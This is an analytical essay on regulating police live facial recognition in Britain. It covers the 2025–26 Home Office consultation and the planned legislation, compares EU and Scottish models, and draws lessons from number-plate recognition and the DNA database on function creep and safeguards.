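The police worry about a law that is too strict. *Scotland Yard can keep using live facial recognition on people in London* reports that, after the ruling, the head of the Met asked Parliament to "enable, rather than over-regulate" new technology. Technology changes faster than Acts of Parliament, so an Act that named particular products or accuracy scores would soon be out of date. Sampson shares the concern about over-regulation but thinks under-regulation is risky too. An Act could address both concerns fairly easily by covering purposes, approval and remedies, which change slowly, and leaving technical standards to a code that ministers update.

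Campaigners have the opposite worry. Big Brother Watch welcomed the promised law but was alarmed that the government also planned a fivefold increase in the technology. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, asked ministers to pause the national roll-out of 40 LFR vans until the consultation's outcome was known. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* goes further, proposing a ban on most uses. If ministers equip every force first, Parliament may find it harder to set strict limits that would leave much of the equipment idle.

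A permissive Act could also make the police harder to challenge. British courts can quash an unlawful police policy, but under the Human Rights Act they can only declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention and leave Parliament to respond. If an Act let police use LFR whenever they thought it necessary and proportionate, a future claimant like Bridges would have a much weaker argument that the police lacked a proper legal basis. Opponents of LFR therefore have a reason to prefer the present muddle to a vague law, although the 2026 ruling has made the muddle less useful to them.

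### The consultation and the government's plan

The Home Office consulted on a legal framework for police use of facial recognition from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. According to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*, it asked whether a new law should also cover voices, walking styles and software that infers emotions, whether police should need independent approval for some uses, and when they could search passport and immigration records. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the consultation received 1,261 online responses and 588 by email, which the government did not treat as representative of the public.

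In *Why the latest consultation on UK police biometrics watchdog*, a column written just after the consultation closed, Sampson said it was "far from clear" that a new framework was needed. By May he had plainly become more convinced that Parliament needed to act, and was arguing for clear and consistent laws. This was not a complete reversal, because his main complaint in February was that the plan covered too little. It focused on the police and left out the shops and members of the public who now supply them with so many of their pictures. It also left out the danger that facial recognition used by other people poses to undercover officers.

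He also asked why facial recognition needed its own regulator. Since 2021 the Forensic Science Regulator has had a statutory role in setting standards for scientific methods used to investigate crime or prepare evidence, and Sampson thinks facial recognition belongs under that regulator. He asks whether the police plan to use it for anything else, and the Met's policy already allows them to use it to look for missing people and protect public events. The forensic regulator would be well placed to judge whether a face search is accurate enough, but whether the police should scan a shopping street is a different kind of judgement.

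Sampson also complains, misleadingly, that data protection rules let wanted people "opt out" of being found. Nobody can leave a watchlist just by asking, though advance notices and signs do let people avoid the cameras. The signs also help make the surveillance open rather than covert, so removing them would create a new legal problem. In the *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO insists that data protection law must stay central to any new system.

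The government answered on 4 November 2026 that it plans to legislate through a Police Reform Bill, which would apply to police and other public bodies in England and Wales that use biometric systems for law enforcement or some kinds of safeguarding. The police would have a statutory code, and businesses that use facial recognition against crime would have a separate one. These changes would meet two of Sampson's objections. Page had made the same point about businesses in *Two cameras, two rules*. Facewatch, where Sampson is a director, would presumably have to follow the code for businesses.

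The Home Office says a new independent body would take over and expand the work of the existing watchdogs. It could take a force to court for breaking the rules and, in extreme cases, seek an injunction to stop the force using the technology. That would be a real improvement on a Commissioner who can only encourage forces to follow the Code. But going to court is slow, and it would help if the new body could also order a force to suspend a system or hand over its records.

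The plan would also require independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. Such a rule might have exposed the problems with the national database search sooner if the police had also been required to publish the results. The replacement software will not be available to forces until 2027, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

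The weakest part of the announcement is the rule about when police may use LFR. Under this rule, use will be "intelligence led and proportionate", so officers will use LFR only when they believe wanted people "could be present" in an area. Wanted people could be present in any busy place, so the British Transport Police could have met this test at the London stations where the system scanned half a million faces without leading to an arrest. The Met's current policy is stricter in its third situation, where police must conclude from specific intelligence that a person is *likely* to be there. If the Act uses the announcement's wording, it will add little to the limits the Met already accepts.

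The law would also have to define who counts as "wanted". At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. The government presents this as a success, and checking that dangerous offenders obey court orders is a good reason for some surveillance. But the police had no grounds to arrest the other 79, and it is unclear how many they suspected of anything beforehand. Parliament could reasonably allow such checks, but it should do so openly rather than by stretching the word "wanted".

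William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but says it lacks detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks which safeguards will be in the Act and which in the code, how officials will judge necessity and proportionality, and whether the new body will have enough money. The first question matters most because ministers can usually change a code more easily than an Act, so a later government could more easily weaken a limit that appears only in the code.

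The government had not laid the bill before Parliament when Webster commented on 17 November, and no published text had been found by early December. There was no new regulator either. On 25 November, the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry that will examine whether police technology delivers its intended benefits (*New inquiry*, 2026), which could give MPs some evidence before they debate the bill.

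### Other models

Matthew Ryder, a senior barrister, proposed a broader law in 2022, in an independent review for the Ada Lovelace Institute. It would have governed the use of biometrics by public and private organisations, whatever the technology, and covered systems that categorise people as well as those that identify them. He also called for a national ethics board with a statutory advisory role, and for public bodies to stop using LFR until a legally binding code was in place. The government instead tried to abolish the Commissioner's office. Its new plan, like Ryder's, includes statutory codes and some coverage of businesses, but it does not pause the use of LFR.

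Scotland already has a statute, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020, which created a commissioner whose code covers DNA, fingerprints and all forms of police images. In *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition*, the Scottish commissioner, Brian Plastow, points out that the law gives the biometrics commissioner for England and Wales no independent oversight of police images. If a Scottish police body breaks the code, Plastow can issue a compliance notice, and if the body does not obey it, he can report the failure to Scotland's highest civil court. The Act is a useful model for enforcement but a poor test of how to control live facial recognition, because police in Scotland had not deployed it when he made the comparison. The Act also does not cover shops or councils, or specify which offences would justify a live search.

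The European Union has the strictest model. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using live biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for particular missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking; to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack; and to find suspects in listed serious crimes, including murder, rape and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years. A country must first pass its own law allowing these uses. A judge or independent authority must then approve each one, though in an emergency police can start at once and apply within 24 hours. The Act has looser rules for searching stored images.

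Liberty wants British law to follow this approach, with a short list of permitted purposes and independent approval. Such a law would end most of the Met's current hotspot deployments, because ordinary theft is not on the EU list and searching for thousands of people from a van is hard to describe as targeted. It would meet most of the campaigners' objections, but the police would lose many of their arrests.

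The EU rules would probably also have prevented the arrest at Denmark Hill. The man was on the watchlist because of a court order, and the police apparently knew of no new offence or particular child in danger, so none of the three EU exceptions clearly covers his case. Britain could keep the requirement for independent approval and also permit searches for people under such court orders, but not for shoplifters.

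## Whether surveillance can be kept within limits

A law that let the police scan streets for sex offenders but not shoplifters would last only until a government wanted to add shoplifters. The cameras would already be in place, so the change would take little more than an amendment. This is the hardest objection for Sampson to answer, because a critic can agree that well-run surveillance works today and still expect the rules to give way. The argument has three premises:

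1. Organisations that own a surveillance system find new uses for it.
2. Later governments inherit the system, including governments that its builders would not have trusted with it.
3. People who think someone may be watching change their behaviour, even if nobody misuses the system.

Critics conclude that a democracy should refuse the capability itself instead of relying on rules about its use.

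### Number-plate recognition as a test

Sampson's own office accepted much of the first premise. *The camera that mistook a woman's jumper for a car* (2021), a post on its official blog, warns that biometric surveillance is so useful that anyone who installs it for one function will probably want to use it for others. Automatic number-plate recognition (ANPR) is a long-running British example of this function creep. An ANPR camera reads the plate of every passing vehicle and checks it against a list of vehicles of interest, much as live facial recognition checks faces. However, the police keep records of plates that don't match, whereas they delete unmatched faces.

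The Home Office developed ANPR to help with port security and find stolen vehicles, according to the historian Ben Taylor. He argues that automation makes each identification so cheap that new uses are hard to resist. In February 2003 London began charging drivers to enter the city centre, using 688 cameras to enforce the charge. According to Statewatch's *Surveillance role for traffic cameras*, the secret role of MI5 and the police in developing the system became public eight days before the launch. Anti-terrorism officers had to apply for access case by case until 2007, when they gained live access to the cameras. In Schneier on Security's *Function Creep in London Congestion-Charge Cameras* (2007), the American security technologist Bruce Schneier predicted that exceptions for routine police work would follow, and less than a month later he added a note saying that it hadn't taken long.

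The police network has also become much larger. It recorded 25 to 35 million number plate reads a day in 2016, according to *Police use of automatic number plate recognition* (2016), and 75 to 80 million by the time of Sampson's 2021–22 report, as summarised by IFSEC Global. The police's own risk assessment, *National ANPR Service* (2025), puts the figure at more than 100 million, from 12,076 sets of cameras and 1,878 mobile ones. It describes the network as possibly the largest of its kind in the world. Councils also run their own cameras.

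The police keep each record for a year, so at that rate they hold about 36 billion at any time. That is an average of nearly 900 for each of Britain's 41.2 million registered vehicles. Almost all the records concern drivers whom nobody suspected of anything.

New users are a better sign of function creep than more cameras, which are not function creep in themselves. The revision history of the *National ANPR Standards for Policing and Law Enforcement* (2026) lists eight bodies that have gained access since November 2021. They include Scotland's food standards and environmental regulators, the Pensions Regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, the prison service and, in July 2026, the Insolvency Service. All of them deal with crime in some way, and each addition is easy to defend. But a single police chief, who leads on ANPR for the National Police Chiefs' Council, approves new organisations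 after deciding that access is necessary and proportionate, and Parliament does not vote on them.

Parliament has not passed an Act to govern the network. Its legal basis is the common law and, in the words of the standards, "a complex framework of legislation of general application". In *Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner speech at the National ANPR Conference*, Sampson (2021) told police that such an important and intrusive system should have an express legal basis. He also recommended judging any new purpose by a test from the Surveillance Camera Code, namely whether that purpose would have justified building the system in the first place. Few people would say that the Insolvency Service's needs justified building a national camera network.

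A system put to a new use also keeps its old error rate. Sampson reports in *Is this the world's most vulnerable national ID system?* that the police accept misreads of up to 5 per cent, which could mean five million mistakes a day at 100 million daily reads. Number plates are also easy to copy. An officer looking for a stolen car can check the plate before acting, but an automatic fine goes straight to the registered owner. Sampson writes that tens of thousands of drivers are receiving penalties because somebody has cloned their plates.

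Other limits on ANPR have held up better. The national system deletes reads after 12 months unless an investigation needs them, and local systems must delete them after 90 days. An officer investigating a burglary can search the last 90 days, but needs an inspector's written authority to go back further. The system logs each search and the reason for it. According to the *National ANPR Service compliance dashboard*, overall compliance was 91 per cent in the first half of 2025, although only 84 per cent of forces and agencies audited the local systems where they store data.

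ANPR technology has spread to clean air zones and parking charges, but councils and car parks process their own data separately, so it is also not quite right to say that the police network now enforces them. ANPR therefore supports the first premise only in part. The police have kept fairly well to the rules on how long they hold the data, but the list of who may use it and why has kept growing.

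### What the next government inherits

Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, an American law professor who wants local control of police technology, proposes a "tyrant test", which means judging a system by what a hostile ruler could do with it, regardless of its buyers' good intentions. *How to Apply the 'Tyrant Test' to Technology* (Hendrix, 2026) introduces his argument with figures from the US Department of Homeland Security, which listed more than 200 uses of AI in January 2026, almost 40 per cent more than the previous July. At least 23 of them involved facial recognition or another form of biometric identification.

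The best evidence for this premise comes from Texas, where a sheriff's office searched a national network of number-plate cameras for a woman it suspected of ending her own pregnancy. net.wars' *Negative externalities* reports that the network, owned by the company Flock Safety, has 83,000 cameras, many of them in states where abortion is legal. The cameras needed no modification to be used this way after the law changed following the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to let states ban abortion.

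In a more serious case, Taylor describes how people used military computers based on civilian police technology to help loyalist paramilitaries choose and kill their victims during the conflict in Northern Ireland. An official review of the murder of the solicitor Patrick Finucane found that much of the information consisted of vehicle registrations, and that using it in this way broke the Army's own rules. Britain had an elected government and written limits throughout. Open Rights Group's *National Vehicle Tracking Database* describes a milder case, in which the car of a man with no criminal record set off an alert in the City of London because the police had seen it at political rallies.

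The tyrant test is hard to use as a pass or fail, because almost everything a state owns would fail it. A hostile ruler could do great harm with tax records or an ordinary police force. The test works better for comparing designs. A ruler who took over ANPR would have a year of everyone's car journeys on the first day, while one who took over today's LFR vans would get the equipment but no history of who had walked past.

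Automatic deletion therefore keeps records of people's past movements from the new ruler, who could still switch deletion off and start keeping records. A defender of LFR might add that a tyrant could buy new cameras anyway, but installing them across a country takes time and money, and people might notice and resist. If the cameras are already there, the ruler might only need to update their software.

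### Does being watched change what people do?

The third premise is about the chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful activities because they fear the consequences of being seen. Schneier takes this further in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, a July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security. He predicts systems that will notice any offence, including littering and jaywalking, identify the offender and impose a fine at once. As a present-day example, he cites Lao Duan, a Chinese man who lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised him at a junction, and an electronic billboard displayed his face, name and identity number with a message that he was untrustworthy.

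The essay's most original argument is that societies need some lawbreaking to improve. Same-sex relationships and cannabis were once widely considered immoral as well as illegal. Opinion changed before the law did, partly because people who broke the law showed others that it was mistaken. Perfect enforcement would have prevented this. The essay overstates the point when it says that progress becomes "impossible", because people can also change laws by campaigning openly. It also describes a system that Britain does not have. LFR compares faces with a list and cannot detect whether a passer-by has dropped litter, although a council that added people to watchlists for suspicious behaviour would bring Britain closer to such a system.

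Schneier's essay relies on a book by the legal scholar Jon Penney, who had tested the idea in a 2016 study of Wikipedia. Penney counted views of 48 articles on subjects related to terrorism before and after newspapers revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013. Views dropped sharply after the news, and a rising trend became a falling one. The study is valuable because it measured what people did, in this case something lawful. But Penney could not randomize who saw the news, so something else may have contributed to the fall. People reading alone at home may also react to surveillance differently from people walking down a street.

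The evidence about street cameras is weaker, because most of it concerns what people say they would do. Some respondents to the Home Office's 2025 survey said they would avoid areas with live facial recognition (LFR) cameras, but they may go there anyway. A better study would choose at random which of several similar public events had cameras, announce the choice beforehand and compare attendance. Nobody seems to have done this for LFR in Britain.

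Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray have studied the effects on officers as well as on the public. They watched the Metropolitan Police's early trials from inside the operation, and in their 2019 report they assessed 42 matches. Officers judged 26 of them credible and managed to stop 22 of the people, 14 of whom the system had misidentified. The software is out of date, but the result is still a warning about relying on human checks, since officers had reviewed and accepted those 14 matches.

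Fussey and Murray (2025), in *Facial Recognition Surveillance*, use the term "compound human rights harm" for the several effects surveillance can have together. This is a useful correction to the Court of Appeal's focus in *Bridges* on one man. A deployment near a protest might slightly reduce each passer-by's privacy, keep some people away from the protest and lead officers to stop the wrong person. A court that considers only one person's scan will miss most of these effects.

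### Sampson's own warnings

Sampson shares more of these fears than his support for police facial recognition might suggest. In *Remember Privacy?* he predicts that "omniveillance", a state's ability to watch all of its people all of the time, is most likely to arrive through a health emergency. Governments would then have a compelling reason to watch everyone, and people would want them to.

In *Pandemic surveillance*, Sampson recalls that local police used drones and ANPR during the Covid lockdowns to look for people breaking the rules. He expects that in the next pandemic the state could also use data from video doorbells, dashcams and the location apps that parents use to follow their children. Many people would volunteer the data, and he asks how the police could refuse it if it might save lives.

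Sampson is particularly worried that proportionality will stop limiting surveillance. A court weighs an intrusion against the danger, so if the danger is millions of deaths, almost any intrusion looks small. In his 2021 speech he applied the same reasoning to climate change, which could make it easy to justify tracking every car. But the measure would still have to be suitable and necessary, and a list of car journeys is little help in identifying who has a virus, however dangerous the virus is.

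Courts would find it hard to judge this in the first weeks of an emergency, when there is little evidence, so time limits are a useful extra protection. Parliament gave most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020 a two-year limit, and England's remaining legal restrictions on daily life had gone by the spring of 2022. States do, then, sometimes give up emergency powers. But the cameras stayed, and the ANPR network kept growing. Sampson asks who would make sure that the next emergency system was switched off, but does not answer. An Act could make it switch off automatically unless Parliament voted to renew it.

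Sampson's second warning is about what machines can measure. He calls the wider range of living signals, such as voice, gait and heartbeat, "zoemetrics". His example, in *Ghost Murmur whispers the arrival of zoemetrics*, is a secret tool that American forces reportedly used to find an airman whose plane had come down in the mountains of Iran. People constantly give off such signals and cannot cover a heartbeat as they might cover a face.

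The heartbeat example shows less than Sampson suggests. Rescuers searching an empty mountainside only need to detect a person, and can assume it is the one they are looking for. Police in a crowded street would have to tell one heartbeat from thousands of others, which is much harder. Still, a law that covered only facial recognition would soon be out of date, and Sampson is right to want rules that do not depend on a particular technology.

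Both warnings lead to his book's closing question of how far the state may shrink everyone's world to catch a suspect. The answer depends partly on what data is kept after the search. A camera that keeps no data on anyone else restricts the suspect briefly, but a permanent record also restricts people the police have not yet thought of looking for.

### A ban, a pause or strict limits

Critics of police facial recognition disagree about how far to restrict it. Schneier's essay supports bans on facial recognition and limits on collecting and keeping data. Big Brother Watch and Statewatch also want to end most or all police use of live facial recognition, JUSTICE and Zoë Garbett want a pause in its expansion, and Liberty would accept strict limits. Fussey and Murray propose a framework for checking human rights risks, which makes sense only if some uses could pass. Webster (2026), the current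 Commissioner, also wants limits, and in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* supports "appropriate and responsible" use under a meaningful system of regulation.

The claim that rules cannot hold supports only some of these positions. If it were completely true, strict limits would be pointless, and a pause would only delay the problem. But a ban is also a rule, and a later government could repeal it. Its practical advantage is that it leaves no cameras, trained staff or contracts in place, so a government that repealed it would have to start again. A pause answers a different complaint, that the police are expanding live facial recognition before Parliament has decided what they may do with it.

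Gikay (2026) argues against bans and pauses. If police had accepted them, he points out, they would not have arrested over 900 wanted people in a single year or commissioned two independent tests for bias, and regulators would have had less evidence for designing safeguards. His point about evidence is stronger than the arrest count, but a pause could exempt supervised trials, and the test that exposed bias in the national database did not require street cameras.

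A ban would still have victims, because it would rule out arrests like the one at Denmark Hill. Sampson has these harms in mind when he writes about the risk of not using the technology. They are easier to see than the harms of function creep, because a newspaper can name an offender whom police failed to catch but not the people who stayed away from a protest.

Private use would also continue unless the ban covered it. Shops could keep running watchlists and police could ask them for the results, which would give officers much of the capability with less supervision. This is a good reason for any ban or limit to cover what the police receive as well as what they operate. It is a weaker reason to have no ban, because the police have much more power than shops do over the people they identify.

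### The DNA comparison

Sampson replies to the pessimists that British police have already adopted breathalysers and DNA profiling responsibly. Breath tests fit that description fairly well. Parliament introduced them in the 1960s with the drink-driving limit, and officers still normally need a reason to test a particular driver, such as suspicion of drinking, a traffic offence or an accident. Police using live facial recognition need no such reason to scan a particular passer-by.

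The history of the police DNA database is much less comforting. Police originally had to destroy the DNA of people who were not convicted. In 2001 Parliament let them keep it, and in 2003 it let them take samples from people arrested for all but minor offences. Although a statute governed the database, it grew beyond its original limits because Parliament changed them.

Two people from Sheffield challenged the policy. Police had arrested one of them, known as S, for attempted robbery when he was 11, and a court acquitted him. Prosecutors dropped a harassment case against the other, Michael Marper. The police refused to destroy their fingerprints and DNA, and the British courts sided with the police. In the House of Lords, Lord Brown called the benefits of the database "manifest" and the objections "threadbare", according to Counsel's *Marper goes Europe*.

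In December 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* that Britain had breached the right to private life. According to Out-Law, the court accepted that the DNA database helped to solve crimes, but objected to its "blanket and indiscriminate" nature. Britain had argued that comparisons with other countries were unfair because it was ahead of them in using DNA. In response, the court held that a state claiming a pioneering role "bears special responsibility" for getting the balance right. The Law Gazette adds that the strong agreement among other countries on limiting the use of DNA left Britain with less discretion.

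Barry Friedman, an American law professor, writes in an endorsement of Fussey and Murray's book that Britain probably uses live facial recognition more than any other democracy. By the court's reasoning, ministers therefore have more to justify.

The court objected to keeping everyone's data indefinitely, without regard to the offence, their age or whether they had been convicted, so the ruling does not condemn LFR itself. *UK DNA database held to be in breach* (2008), a legal blog post, goes too far in reading it as a rejection of retention in principle, whatever the safeguards on access. A van that deletes an unmatched face at once is very different from the indefinite retention the court objected to. Keeping old custody photographs of unconvicted people is much closer to it. ANPR falls in between, since it keeps records of innocent drivers, but only for a year, and a number plate reveals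 far less than DNA.

Parliament eventually complied with the Strasbourg ruling by passing the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which set time limits for keeping DNA and fingerprints. Police removed about 1.7 million DNA profiles of children and unconvicted people from the database. Function creep is therefore reversible, and the police can delete records on this scale when the law clearly requires it. But they did not do so on their own initiative, and the change required a court defeat and several more years.

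Even then, the safeguards needed somebody to apply them. While the Commissioner's post was vacant, decisions to keep DNA and fingerprints on national security grounds piled up without independent oversight, as the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes Annual Report for England and Wales* reports. The safeguard was still law, but the government had not filled the post.

DNA is therefore a good precedent for regulating facial recognition, but not for trusting the police to regulate themselves. Fixed dates for destroying data have lasted best for both DNA and ANPR, while limits that depend on someone judging each new use to be proportionate have given way more easily. For LFR, the nearest equivalent would be an Act requiring police to delete unmatched faces immediately, so that a force or a minister could not stop the deletions by rewriting a policy.
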